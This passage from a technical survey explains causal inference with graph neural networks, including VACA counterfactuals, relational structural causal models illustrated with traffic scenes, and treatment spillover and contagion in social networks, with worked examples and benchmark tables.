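where W, W₁ and W₂ are independent standard normal noise. In both models, Y has mean aX and variance 1 + X², whether X is observed or set from outside, so no experiment can separate them. Now take someone with X = 0 and Y = w, and ask about X = 1. In one model the answer is exactly a + √2 · w. In the other it is a + w + W₂, and W₂ could be anything, because it had no effect on Y when X was 0. A trained VACA returns whichever answer its decoder happens to favour. *VACA* itself warns users about the identifiability of counterfactuals.

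VACA can partly handle hidden confounding. If some variables share an unrecorded cause, or nobody knows how they affect one another, VACA can merge them into a single node with one hidden variable. This preserves their correlation, but the model then cannot estimate the effect of one variable in the group on another.

### How well it did

Nobody can observe true counterfactuals in real data, so the main tests use simulated systems with known equations. The loan system imitates a German credit dataset and has seven variables: gender, age, education, loan amount, loan duration, income and savings. Its longest paths have three edges, such as the one from gender to education to income to savings, so the decoder needs two hidden layers. The adult system imitates census data and has eleven variables, and its longest path also has three edges.

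*VACA* compares its model with two others. MultiCVAE trains a separate autoencoder for each variable given its parents. CAREFL is a normalizing flow, a chain of functions that turns noise into data and can be inverted exactly. It uses only the causal order of the variables, so it can't take full advantage of arrows missing from the causal graph. All figures are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

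| System | Model | Discrepancy, records | Discrepancy, interventions | Error in interventional mean | Counterfactual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | MultiCVAE | 90.38 | 213.65 | 12.24 | 40.98 |
| | CAREFL | 22.10 | 27.38 | 6.74 | 11.15 |
| | VACA | 2.22 | 6.87 | 4.35 | 10.30 |
| Adult | MultiCVAE | 140.15 | 155.52 | 12.18 | 39.96 |
| | CAREFL | 31.31 | 34.31 | 12.54 | 1.23 |
| | VACA | 4.51 | 12.68 | 1.65 | 5.33 |

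VACA reproduces the records and the interventional distributions best on both systems. MultiCVAE does badly, probably because it trains each variable separately and errors in one variable spread to its descendants. On counterfactuals, VACA and CAREFL do about equally well on the loan system, but CAREFL's error on the adult system is less than a quarter of VACA's. Unlike population questions, counterfactuals depend on recovering the noise. CAREFL does this exactly by inverting its functions, whereas VACA's encoder only approximates it, which likely explains CAREFL's advantage.

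The paper also uses VACA to audit credit decisions on the real German data. A classifier is counterfactually fair if its prediction would stay the same had the applicant's sex been different, along with whatever that difference would have changed. A classifier that used all the variables had an unfairness score of 14.0, where 0 is fair. One that used VACA's hidden variables without the one for sex scored 0.5, with similar accuracy. But VACA generated the counterfactuals for this audit, so a mistake in its model of sex and credit would affect both the classifier and its score.

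Later results are less favorable to VACA. Stumpf and Quinzan retested it in 2026 against newer models that also take causal structure as given. BGM, from 2023, represents each structural equation as an invertible function and needs the full graph. CFM, from 2025, learns a flow and needs only a causal ordering. The comparison also included a trivial method that copies a person's record and changes only the intervened variable. The table gives the mean squared error of counterfactuals, multiplied by 100,000, for the linear triangle and the loan system.

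| Method | Triangle | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the record | 1,100 | 1,430 |
| VACA | 702 | 11,410 |
| BGM | 45 | 191 |
| CFM | 17 | 152 |
| VACA, trained on true counterfactuals | 7.2 | 26 |
| BGM, trained on true counterfactuals | 1.6 | 21 |
| CFGNP, trained on true counterfactuals | 0.3 | 6.6 |

On the loan system, VACA's error is eight times that of copying. The error, 0.114, is close to the 0.103 reported in the original paper, so a bad training run probably doesn't explain it. The models with invertible functions do much better, seemingly for the same reason CAREFL did on the adult system. Causal normalizing flows, developed by Javaloy and colleagues in 2023, are also part of this line of work and likewise require only an ordering.

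All these models depend on the causal structure they are given. Stumpf and Quinzan replaced the true loan graph with one that a causal discovery method had estimated, and the two graphs differed by nine edge changes. With the estimated graph, BGM's error rose from 0.0019 to 0.80, CFM's from 0.0015 to 0.81, and VACA's from 0.11 to 0.89.

### Labelling the arrows instead of leaving edges out

The last row of the table describes a different design, the Counterfactual Graph Neural Process (CFGNP), which needs no causal graph. It receives the person's record, the value set by the intervention, and 100 other records from the same system. Within each of the 100 records, every variable exchanges messages with every other. The network then condenses the 100 records into one summary per variable and combines these summaries with the person's record.

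It then builds two copies of the set of variables, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. Within each copy, every pair of variables has an edge. Between the copies, edges connect only the two versions of the same variable, such as actual and counterfactual income. This mirrors the theory, in which the two worlds are connected only through their shared background variables. The output is a distribution for each counterfactual value.

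CFGNP learns from pairs of a record and its true counterfactual, which in practice come from simulations. Its figures in the table are for a network trained and tested on the same simulated system, which is a large advantage. The rows for VACA and BGM with the same kind of training show how much of the gain comes from this advantage. VACA's error on the loan system, for example, falls by a factor of more than 400. When Stumpf and Quinzan trained CFGNP only on other, randomly generated systems, its error on the linear triangle was 744 in the table's units instead of 0.3.

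They also compared two ways to supply the true causal graph when it is available. One version, like iVGAE and VACA, allowed messages only along the true arrows. The other kept all the edges and labelled each with its causal role, such as parent, child, ancestor or descendant. The labelled version had the lower error on six of seven test systems, all except a five-variable system in which noise multiplies the causes' effects. On the loan system, the errors were 0.000054 with labels and 0.00023 with restricted messages.

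Stumpf and Quinzan attribute the result to how they simplified the network. It has no nodes for the background variables, so each ordinary node must also represent its own. Their proof that this simplification loses nothing assumes that every variable can receive messages from every other, which is no longer true when the edges are restricted.

Distance may also contribute. By their formula, the network has three layers for seven variables. In the loan system, gender affects savings in two steps through income and in three through education and then income, and information from the actual record may need another step to cross between the copies. With all edges present, information can take shorter routes. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because the labels also cut the error by a factor of five on a five-variable linear system in which no directed path is longer than one arrow. Restricting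 messages also keeps causes from receiving evidence from their effects, and the network may need that evidence to work out how the system behaves from the 100 records.

The two versions treat a missing arrow differently. In VACA, a variable that isn't an ancestor of X₃ cannot affect X₃, whatever the training data look like. Labels don't rule out such an effect, because the network learns from correct answers how to use them. Here, with 100 records to learn from, CFGNP did almost as well without the graph as with the labelled one.

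### Intervening on a single message

The interventions so far set the value of a variable. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models*, the source of the synapse example in the first section, also defines an intervention on a single message. It writes each structural equation as a GNN update. A function H turns the value of parent j into a message to i, a switch Aⱼᵢ sets the message to zero if the arrow is absent, and a function F combines the messages with noise. An edge intervention replaces H on a single arrow and leaves the parent's value and all other messages alone.

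Such interventions can distinguish models that setting variables cannot. Suppose one system computes W = x(y + z), another computes W = xy + xz, and we can observe only W. Both give the same W for every choice of x, y and z. Now take x = 2 and y = z = 1, and change x to 3 only on the arrow from x into the first multiplication. The first system has only one multiplication, so it gives 3 × 2 = 6, while the second gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5.

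The same thing happens in a simulated human retina. In one version, the connections between light receptors and the next layer of cells are intact. In the other, 40% are blocked and the rest are strengthened by a factor of 1/0.6, which keeps the average input about the same. Fixing the voltage of a receptor produced similar responses in both versions, with a mean discrepancy of 0.044. Changing the strength of the connections raised the discrepancy to 0.131. The test used only two simulated patches of retina, but the result agrees with a proof in the same paper that setting variables is not enough to predict the effect of changing an edge when the edges are hidden.

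The difficulty with a trained GNN is that its messages are not unique. For example, X := Z AND U can be written as the sum of the message Z and the remainder U − (Z OR U), or as the sum of a message that is always 0 and the remainder Z AND U. Both give the same X, but replacing the message has different effects in each. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* therefore requires either a fixed way of splitting the equations or a physical channel, such as a synapse, that the message represents. Training on records of the variables does not provide either.

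## Traffic scenes: objects, relations and causes in one model

iVGAE and VACA use a causal graph as the relational graph of a GNN. They can do this because every record has the same variables: each applicant in the loan system has an income, a loan amount and so on. Traffic scenes have no such fixed list. One junction may have a single signal and two cars, the next three signals and a crowd of pedestrians, and a driver reacts only to the signals and pedestrians that concern their own car. A model of such scenes needs to represent which objects are present and what relations hold among them, as well as what affects what. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, keep these two kinds of information apart and combine them to get a causal graph for each scene.

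### From general rules to a particular scene

The model starts with a schema, a vocabulary that all scenes share. The traffic schema has three types of object, each with one attribute that has two possible values. A signal shows "walk" or "drive", a pedestrian crosses or waits, and a car brakes or goes. The schema also includes the possible relations. A signal can control a pedestrian or a car, and a pedestrian can be in a car's path.

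A relational skeleton lists the objects in one scene and the relations that hold among them, but not the values of their attributes. Skeleton A, a slip lane, has one signal, two pedestrians and two cars:

- Signal 1 controls both pedestrians and car 1, but not car 2.
- Pedestrian 1 is in the path of car 1 only.
- Pedestrian 2 is in the path of both cars.

A GNN could take this skeleton as its relational graph. The nodes are entities, and the edges don't show what affects what.

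The relational causal graph does show this, but only in general terms. Its nodes are kinds of attribute, such as "car brakes", and don't refer to any particular car. Arrows run from signals to crossing, from signals to braking, and from crossing to braking. Each arrow has a condition. For example, a signal affects a car's braking only if the signal controls that car. An arrow can also have an aggregator, a function such as OR or a count that combines the values of any number of related objects into one.

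A relational SCM adds one equation for each kind of attribute. Ejaz and Bareinboim use these:

signal shows "walk" := U₁

pedestrian crosses := U₂ XOR (every signal controlling the pedestrian shows "walk")

car brakes := U₃ XOR (some signal controlling the car shows "walk", OR some pedestrian in its path crosses)

Every object has its own independent noise term, which equals 1 with probability 0.3 for signals, 0.4 for pedestrians and 0.2 for cars. XOR reverses the outcome when the noise is 1. A driver with a reason to brake therefore brakes 80% of the time, and a driver without one brakes 20% of the time.

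Applying these rules to a skeleton gives the ground causal graph, an ordinary causal graph over the attributes of particular objects. For skeleton A, it has five nodes and six arrows. Signal 1 affects car 1 and both pedestrians, pedestrian 1 affects car 1, and pedestrian 2 affects both cars. The same rules would give a different ground causal graph for another skeleton.

The skeleton and the ground causal graph are different graphs. In skeleton A, the six arrows match the six relations one for one only because each type of object has a single attribute. Ejaz and Bareinboim also describe 100 students who form 50 pairs of friends. Tutoring raises a student's chance of a high grade average from 0.3 to 0.7, but only if the friend has tutoring too. The skeleton has one friendship per pair. The ground causal graph has four arrows per pair, because each student's tutoring affects both students'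 grades, and it has no arrow between the two grades.

The difference matters when a school tutors only some students. If it tutors everyone, the relational SCM and an ordinary SCM in which a student's own tutoring is enough both predict a gain of 0.4. If it tutors one student in each pair, the ordinary SCM predicts an average gain of 0.2, while the relational SCM predicts no gain.

The general rules may contain a loop. A car's braking can affect the braking of the car behind it, which gives an arrow from "car brakes" to itself. The ground causal graph still has no cycle, because two cars can't each be behind the other.

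### One mechanism, different effects

The model for skeleton A is an ordinary SCM, so interventions work as in the earlier sections. Suppose a police officer makes pedestrian 1 wait, whatever the signal shows. The driver of car 1 still has a reason to brake if the signal shows "walk", which has probability 0.3, or if it shows "drive" and pedestrian 2 crosses anyway, which has probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Together these make 0.58, and so

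P(car 1 brakes | do(pedestrian 1 waits)) = 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.548

If the officer makes pedestrian 1 cross, the driver always has a reason to brake, and the probability is 0.8. The same calculation for other interventions gives this table:

| Intervention | Car 1 brakes | Car 2 brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 1 waits | 0.548 | 0.476 |
| Pedestrian 1 crosses | 0.8 | 0.476 |
| Pedestrian 2 waits | 0.548 | 0.2 |
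| Pedestrian 2 crosses | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Signal 1 shows "drive" | 0.584 | 0.44 |
| Signal 1 shows "walk" | 0.8 | 0.56 |

Both cars have the same braking equation, but the effect of a crossing pedestrian on a car's chance of braking varies with the pedestrian and the car. Pedestrian 1 is not in car 2's path and has no effect on it. Pedestrian 2 raises car 2's chance of braking by 0.6, since its driver has no other reason to brake, but raises car 1's by only 0.252, because the signal or pedestrian 1 may already have given that driver a reason. The signal affects car 2 only through pedestrian 2.

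Seeing pedestrian 1 wait is different from making them wait. Under these equations a pedestrian waits 40% of the time when the signal shows "walk" and 60% of the time when it shows "drive", so a waiting pedestrian is evidence for "drive". The probability of "walk" falls from 0.3 to 0.12/0.54 ≈ 0.222. With pedestrian 1 waiting, car 1 brakes with probability 0.8 if the signal shows "walk" and 0.44 if it shows "drive". The two answers weight these figures differently:

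- Seeing: 0.222 × 0.8 + 0.778 × 0.44 = 0.52
- Doing: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.548

The signal is a confounder here, as severity was for the patients, and the second line is a backdoor adjustment. The confounding also produces an association between pedestrian 1 and car 2, although pedestrian 1 has no effect on car 2. Car 2 brakes with probability 0.487 when we see pedestrian 1 cross and 0.467 when we see them wait, but its probability of braking would be the same whether the officer ordered pedestrian 1 to cross or to wait.

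### What data from other scenes cannot settle

A designer of a driving system would like to record some scenes and use them to make predictions about others. Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that this is impossible without further assumptions, even if the predictions are only about what an observer would see without intervening. For any relational SCM, any set of recorded skeletons and any new skeleton, there is another relational SCM that produces the same data in every recorded skeleton but different data in the new one.

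In their example, the rival model's braking rule combines the signals controlling a car by XOR instead of OR, so two signals that both show "walk" cancel out. The two rules agree when a car has at most one signal, as every car in skeleton A does, so even unlimited data from skeleton A can't distinguish them. Skeleton C, a larger junction, has a car with two signals. If both show "walk" and nobody crosses, the car brakes with probability 0.8 under the OR rule and 0.2 under the XOR rule.

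The general proof uses a more artificial rival. A rule in a relational SCM can depend on any condition on the objects and relations that first-order logic can express, including one that describes the new skeleton completely, such as "there is exactly one signal, there are exactly two pedestrians, and so on". The rival follows the original rules unless that condition holds, in which case one attribute becomes pure noise. This rival is implausible as a theory of traffic, but the XOR rule shows that less contrived ones exist.

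The theorem also applies to GNNs that predict on unfamiliar graphs. Both models in the proof use one function for all cars, so parameter sharing alone cannot guarantee that a network will generalise. Ejaz and Bareinboim conclude that when GNNs succeed in practice, their success depends on additional assumptions, such as smooth functions or a suitable architecture.

A second theorem concerns a single skeleton. If at least one type of object has two or more observed attributes, even complete observational data from a scene leave some effects in that scene undetermined. This does not follow directly from the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because its proof allows any alternative SCM. Here the alternative must use the same functions and noise probabilities for all objects of a type.

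The proof builds a rival model that responds differently to an intervention. An extended version of the traffic example also records whether each pedestrian looks alert. In the original model, a hidden intention to cross, which 40% of pedestrians have, determines alertness and influences crossing, but alertness itself does not affect crossing. The rival's crossing rule compares alertness with intention. If they agree, the pedestrian behaves as in the original model, and if they disagree, the pedestrian always crosses. They always agree in the records, so the two models produce identical data. Making every pedestrian alert creates a disagreement for the 60% who do not intend to cross. In skeleton A, the probability of crossing is then 0.46 in the original model and 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.88 in the rival.

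### What a relational causal graph makes possible

A relational causal graph rules out many rival models. Ejaz and Bareinboim show that, within one skeleton, any effect that ordinary methods can identify from the ground causal graph is also identifiable in the relational setting. One example is the signal's effect, which backdoor adjustment identifies. But if ordinary causal inference cannot determine how one attribute of an object affects another attribute of the same object, data about how that object's neighbours behave won't help.

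To transfer the probability that a car brakes, given its signals and pedestrians, from one skeleton to another, we need a recorded car whose signals and pedestrians can take every combination of values that the new car's can. Hidden confounders must not affect the braking of either car. Car 2 in skeleton C has one signal and two pedestrians in its path, just like car 1 in skeleton A, so we can use car 1's braking probabilities for it. If there are no hidden confounders anywhere and every attribute in the new scene has a match of this kind, we can derive the scene's whole observational distribution.

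An effect transfers from one skeleton to another in two steps. To find how car 2 in skeleton C responds if both pedestrians in its path are made to cross, we first use C's ground causal graph to write a formula that adjusts for the car's signal. We then fill in each term of the formula from skeleton A.

Car 1 in skeleton C has two signals, and no car in skeleton A can be used in its place. This affects causal questions too. Ejaz and Bareinboim compare the original rule with one that reverses the outcome whenever two or more of a car's signals show "walk". Data from skeleton A cannot be used to tell the two rules apart. When both pedestrians in the car's path are made to cross, the car brakes with probability 0.8 under the original rule and 0.91 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.746 under the second, because both signals show "walk" 9% of the time.

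Knowing the aggregator closes this gap. If the relational causal graph specifies that signals affect braking only through OR, all that matters about a car's signals is whether at least one shows "walk". Car 1 in skeleton A covers both possibilities, so its data are enough for a car with any number of signals. The graph also rules out XOR. But the aggregator has to be known from outside the data, since OR and XOR fit skeleton A equally well.

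### Relational neural causal models

The neural causal models from the previous section have one network per variable. A relational neural causal model has one network per kind of attribute and reuses it for every object with that attribute, so the traffic model has three networks however many cars there are. The braking network receives a car's noise term, counts of the car's signals in each state, and counts of the pedestrians crossing or waiting in its path. The relational causal graph determines which inputs each network gets.

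Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that, for any relational SCM, some relational neural causal model has the same causal graph and gives the same observational, interventional and counterfactual answers in every skeleton. The proof assumes attributes with finitely many values, a limit on the number of related objects, and no hidden confounders between different objects. The result guarantees that such a model exists, but training on a few scenes may find a different one that fits the same data.

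To check whether a causal effect is identifiable, the algorithm trains two copies of the model on the same data. Both are trained to fit the data, but one makes the effect as low as possible and the other makes it as high as possible. If the two answers agree, the effect is identifiable and the algorithm returns it; otherwise it reports failure. With finite data, the copies fit the data only approximately, and their answers agree only approximately.

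In a test of this check, models trained on scenes with two cars answered questions about scenes with three. The gap between the copies shrank almost to zero for the effect of one car's attribute on another car, which is identifiable. It stayed wide for an effect within a single car, where a hidden confounder makes the answer indeterminate. But the identifiable case was easy. According to the accompanying proof, no directed path connects the two attributes, so the correct answer is no effect.

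In the main experiment, which measures accuracy, Ejaz and Bareinboim generated 10,000 observational samples from each training skeleton, using random mechanisms that all objects of a type share, and repeated the process with 10 random seeds. They withheld the aggregators, which makes transfer harder. Two of the baselines are neural causal models that flatten each scene into triples of a signal, a pedestrian and a car. One uses every possible triple, which gives four rows for a scene with skeleton A. The other keeps only the triples whose members are all related to one another, which gives two rows for the same scene.

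The paper's two versions test these models with different interventions. In the March 2026 version, Ejaz and Bareinboim set all of a car's signals to "walk" and made all pedestrians in its path cross. The relational model's error was often at least ten times lower than that of the flattened models in the identifiable cases. But this intervention fixes every cause of braking except the noise, so no confounding remains to adjust for. The June version sets only the pedestrians, which leaves the signals as confounders for some cars, and the relational model's error was often about a hundred times lower. For car 2 in skeleton C, a relational model trained only on skeleton A outperformed flattened models trained on skeleton C.

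The June version also adds a baseline that uses the relations but not the causal graph. This network predicts braking from the number and states of a car's signals and pedestrians, and answers the causal question by averaging over training cars with the required number of crossing pedestrians. A variant averages only over those that also have the same numbers of signals and pedestrians as the car in question. The variant did well on one car with no confounding, where observing and intervening gave the same answer. Elsewhere the relational causal model was usually far more accurate, which suggests that the relations alone are not enough.

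As the theory predicts, the relational model failed when it was trained only on skeleton A and tested on a car with two signals. Adding training data from skeleton B, which includes such a car, restored its accuracy.

In further tests, models trained on skeletons with up to 50 objects kept their accuracy on new skeletons with up to 75. More objects also mean more training examples for each shared mechanism, which may be why error fell slightly between 10 and 20 objects. But each object had about the same number of neighbours in every test, so the results don't show how well the method works at a crowded crossing. Sharing can also speed up the calculation of effects. *Lifted Causal Inference* (Luttermann, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses one representative for a group of indistinguishable objects and still gets exact answers.

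### How this differs from message passing

The braking network works much like a GNN update. It applies the same function to every car and combines the values of a varying number of neighbours, regardless of their order.

A relational SCM shares a function only among objects of the same type, which the 2009 model of Scarselli and colleagues could also do. Objects of one type are much more likely to share a mechanism than different variables are, so a relational SCM avoids iVGAE's difficulty of fitting every mechanism into one pair of functions.

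In an ordinary GNN, messages often travel both ways along an edge, so a car's state could influence the representation of a pedestrian. In the relational SCM, information moves only from cause to effect, and the model computes each attribute once, after its causes, instead of updating it layer by layer. Each equation also has a noise term, so the model defines a distribution over whole scenes. An intervention on one pedestrian replaces that pedestrian's equation, while all the others keep the shared function.

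Ejaz and Bareinboim state that the input graphs of GNNs "are not causal graphs", and that an ordinary GNN doesn't treat a change to a node's features or a new edge as an intervention. In a relational SCM, removing a relation from the skeleton has a definite meaning, because the rules then apply to a different scene. If pedestrian 1 is no longer in the path of car 1, the car brakes with probability 0.548, the same as when the officer makes the pedestrian wait. The probabilities are equal because the OR rule treats an absent pedestrian like a waiting one, but they could differ under a majority vote.

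### Earlier relational models and the remaining limits

The idea of general rules that apply to particular objects is older than GNNs. *Learning Probabilistic Relational Models* (Friedman, Getoor and colleagues, 1999) showed how to learn such rules from databases. The rules allow an object's properties to depend on those of related objects. These models describe probabilities and don't define interventions.

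In 2010, Marc Maier, David Jensen and their colleagues introduced relational causal models and an algorithm for learning them. *Identifying Independence in Relational Models* (Jensen, 2012) showed that d-separation gives wrong answers when applied directly to the general rules. In the traffic example, the rules have one node for "pedestrian crosses", but two pedestrians are dependent if they share a signal and independent if they don't, and a single node cannot represent both cases. The group therefore introduced an intermediate graph that covers all possible ground graphs, and based the learning algorithm in *A Sound and Complete Algorithm for Learning Causal Models from Relational Data* (2013) on it. Lee and Honavar later simplified the search for the rules in *On Learning Causal Models from Relational Data*.

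According to Ejaz and Bareinboim, these models still encode only independencies and lack a definition of interventions and counterfactuals. *Causal Relational Learning* (Salimi, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) uses a language of simple rules to pose causal questions about relational databases, but its method needs data from the same skeleton that the question is about. The next section covers the related problem of estimating how a treatment spreads through a real network, which is usually fixed.

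All the scenes in these experiments are simulated, and the simulator satisfies the method's assumptions. Each attribute takes one of a few values, and a scene is a snapshot without speeds, distances or time. The theory of transfer allows continuous attributes, but the neural version does not yet. The method also excludes hidden causes that different objects share, such as low sun that dazzles every driver at a junction.

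The researcher supplies the relational causal graph, and how much a mistake in it matters depends on the question. Ejaz and Bareinboim asked how car 2 in skeleton C would respond if both pedestrians in its path were made to cross. Leaving out the arrow from signals to pedestrians made little difference, probably because the intervention removes that arrow anyway. Leaving out the arrow from signals to cars made the results much worse, because the model could no longer adjust for the signal. Letting every signal and pedestrian affect every car also made the results worse, but by less.

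Using the wrong aggregator can do just as much harm. Accuracy fell substantially when the model used a majority vote and the true rule used counts. The opposite mistake did little harm, because the majority can be worked out from the counts. A researcher who is unsure which rule is true can therefore use counts, but the model then can't make predictions for cars with more signals than any car in the data.

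Learning the graph from data would remove some of this burden. *Relational Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (Piras, Negro and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where the causal rules and possible hidden confounders are both unknown. The model also requires the skeletons, and for a car on the road, obtaining them means recognising from camera images which signal controls which lane.

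## Treatments that spread through a social network

A study of a vaccine, an advertisement or a loan offer usually concerns one fixed network of people, only some of whom receive the treatment. Causal inference ordinarily assumes that a person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. This is false for a flu vaccine, which can also protect the recipient's friends. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2014) uses the term interference for any setting in which one person's treatment may affect another person's outcome.

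### The causal graph for two friends

Ana and Ben are friends. Each has background traits, a vaccination status and an outcome, the number of days they are ill with flu. Without interference, the causal graph is two separate triangles like the one for the hospital patients, with traits in place of severity. Interference adds an arrow from Ben's vaccination to Ana's illness and another from Ana's vaccination to Ben's illness.

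The friendship is a single edge in the relational graph. It makes several arrows between the two triangles plausible but doesn't prove that any exist. The arrows that exist determine what a researcher must adjust for when estimating how the two vaccinations affect Ana's illness. The first row below has only the interference arrows, and each later row adds something to the first.

| Arrows between the friends | Example | Adjust for |
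|---|---|---|
| Ben's vaccination → Ana's illness, and the reverse | A vaccinated Ben is less likely to infect Ana | Ana's traits |
| Also Ben's traits → Ana's illness | Ben works in a hospital and picks up infections there | Ana's and Ben's traits |
| Also Ben's traits → Ana's vaccination | Ben is keen on vaccines and persuades Ana | Ana's traits |
| Also shared surroundings → both vaccinations and illnesses | Their crowded office runs a vaccine clinic | Ana's traits and the surroundings |

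In the second row, Ben's job influences both his vaccination and Ana's illness, which opens a backdoor path between them even if Ana's traits are the only influence on her own vaccination.

The arrow from Ben's vaccination to Ana's illness also leaves out the steps in between. The vaccine protects Ana mostly by making Ben less likely to fall ill and infect her. This effect works through contagion, in which one person's outcome affects another's. Ana's and Ben's illnesses on the same day can't cause each other, so Ogburn and VanderWeele draw a separate node for each person on each day, with arrows from one day to the next. Either friend can infect the other, but the graph has no cycle because these arrows only point forward in time. In direct interference, the treatment reaches the other person without passing through the first person's outcome. If Ben gets advice from a nutritionist and cooks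 for Ana, her cholesterol may fall whether or not his does.

Two people with no tie in the network may still influence each other. *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* (2026) contrasts a model in which influence travels along the observed ties with one in which influence depends on how likely two people are to connect.

### Exposure and spillover among four people

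If any person's vaccination can affect anyone else, each person's outcome may depend on everyone's treatments. Four people have 16 possible treatment assignments, and 30 people have more than a billion. Researchers therefore use an exposure mapping, a function that reduces everyone's treatments to the few facts that matter for one person. A common mapping keeps only the person's own treatment and the number of their friends who are treated.

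Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan are friends in a row, so that Ana knows only Ben, and Dan knows only Cara. Their illness follows an invented rule:

days ill = 10 − 4 × (own vaccination) − 2 × (number of vaccinated friends)

Ana and Ben get the vaccine.

| Person | Vaccinated | Vaccinated friends | Days ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | yes | 1 | 4 |
| Cara | no | 1 | 8 |
| Dan | no | 0 | 10 |

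The direct effect, which Ogburn and VanderWeele call the unit-level effect, is the effect of changing a person's own treatment while everyone else's stays the same, and here it is −4 days. The spillover effect is the effect of changing other people's treatments while the person's own stays the same. For Cara, who would have been ill for 10 days if Ben had not had the vaccine, the spillover effect is −2 days. The total effect is the sum of the two. If everyone rather than nobody had the vaccine, Ben would be ill for 2 days instead of 10. His own vaccination would account for 4 of the 8 days avoided, and his friends' vaccinations for the other 4. The average over all four people would fall from 10 days to 3.

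Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people gives 4 − 9 = −5 days, which is neither the direct effect nor the average total effect of −7. If Ben and Dan had received the vaccine instead, the same comparison would give 6 − 7 = −1, because Cara would benefit from two vaccinated friends.

The example has both kinds of graph, because the friendships determine whose vaccination enters whose equation. In *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with a network of people and a separate causal diagram of their features and combine the two, much as Ejaz and Bareinboim derive a ground causal graph. People with different neighbourhoods then follow different equations. To recover a common equation, Dai and colleagues assume that one shared function summarises each person's neighbourhood and another computes the outcome from that summary, which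 serves as an exposure mapping.

### Why friends behave alike

Friends often behave alike, but this isn't enough to show that they influence each other. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian to jump, which is influence. They may have become friends because they both love thrills, which is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Or they may both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapsed in 1940, in which case their shared surroundings explain the jumps.

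Shalizi and Thomas prove that influence and homophily generally can't be told apart in observational data if some of the traits behind the friendship are unrecorded. The path responsible is

Joey's earlier behaviour ← Joey's trait → friendship ← Ian's trait → Ian's later behaviour

The friendship is a collider on this path, and a study of friends conditions on it, which opens the path.

Suppose half the population are thrill-seekers, and each year 60% of them go bungee jumping, against 20% of everyone else. In 80% of friendships, the two friends are of the same type, and nobody influences anybody. Joey and Ian are friends. If Joey jumped last year, he is a thrill-seeker with probability 0.75, which makes Ian one with probability 0.65. Ian then jumps this year with probability 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.46. If Joey did not jump, Ian's probability is 0.36. It would be 0.40 whether someone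 had forced Joey to jump or prevented him from jumping, so the 10-point gap comes from the similarity between friends, though it could be mistaken for influence.

The researcher can close the path only by observing either the traits that influence the behaviour or the traits that influence the friendship. Adjusting for Ian's own earlier behaviour, adding a third friend or assuming that every relationship is linear doesn't close it. In the example, the gap disappears if we compare Ians of the same type. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) doubts that researchers can often observe the traits they need, because social network data rarely include enough of them and collecting them is expensive.

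In 2007, Christakis and Fowler concluded that obesity spreads between friends. Part of their evidence was that when only one of two people named the other as a friend, the association was stronger in one direction, whereas shared surroundings should affect both people alike. The asymmetry also appeared when Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with homophily but no influence.

The 2026 paper on network smoothing tries to account for the unrecorded traits by representing them as positions in a hidden space that shapes who connects with whom. This helps only if the traits that matter are reflected in the pattern of ties. *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* (2026) instead calculates how much influence remains after allowing for an assumed strength of homophily. It applies this method to votes by US legislators on TARP, the 2008 bank rescue.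 The data suggest that connected legislators influenced one another's votes, and this conclusion still holds if latent homophily was mild, but the votes aren't enough to determine whether it was.

### What randomisation settles

Suppose a coin flip decides whether Joey gets a voucher for a free jump, so the voucher is independent of his traits and Ian's. If Ian jumps more often when Joey has a voucher, beyond what chance explains, the voucher caused the increase. A more accurate list of friendships can't replace the coin flip, because Shalizi and Thomas's proof already assumes that the researcher observes the friendships without error.

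Randomisation doesn't remove interference, and researchers measuring spillover still have to account for the network. If each person gets the vaccine with probability 0.2, someone with one friend has a 20% chance of having at least one vaccinated friend, and someone with five friends has a 67% chance. People with many friends may differ in other ways, so researchers have to compare people with equal numbers of friends or weight them by their chances of exposure. Randomising the vaccine also doesn't show whether it protects friends through contagion or by some other route.

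*Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference* (Shirani and Bayati, 2023) estimates the total effect without knowing the network. The method requires a randomised experiment that runs over many periods. In its model, each person's next outcome is a weighted sum of messages from everyone, where a message depends on the sender's current outcome, treatments and traits. This resembles a GNN layer, but the messages represent real influences, and nobody observes the weights. If the weights are independent random draws with a common mean, the average outcome in a large population follows its own simple equation.

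One of their simulations shows why this works:

next outcome = −1 + 0.8 × (friends' average outcome) + (share of friends treated) + (own treatment) + noise

If everyone receives the treatment, the average outcome settles at 5, the solution to y = −1 + 0.8y + 2. If nobody does, it settles at −5. The total effect is therefore 10, but the direct effect is only 1, and a simple comparison of treated and untreated people recovers the direct effect.

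The experiment treats 20% of people in the first stage and 50% in the second. If everyone has the same number of friends, the average outcome settles at −3 and then at 0. A straight line through those two points gives −5 at 0% treated and 5 at 100%, and drawing it doesn't require knowing who is friends with whom. Shirani and Bayati's method is a more general version that also uses the periods before the outcome settles. It still assumes that the response keeps the same form beyond the treatment levels tried.

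The method estimated the total effect accurately on a simulated network of ten clusters. Randomising whole clusters, the usual remedy, still gave a biased estimate on that network because people had on average 0.9 ties outside their own cluster and 5 within it. The method was slightly biased when tested with simulated outcomes on a real Facebook network of 4,039 people and 88,234 ties. Shirani and Bayati think this may be because the network is small or does not fully meet their assumptions.

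### GNNs as a way to adjust for confounding

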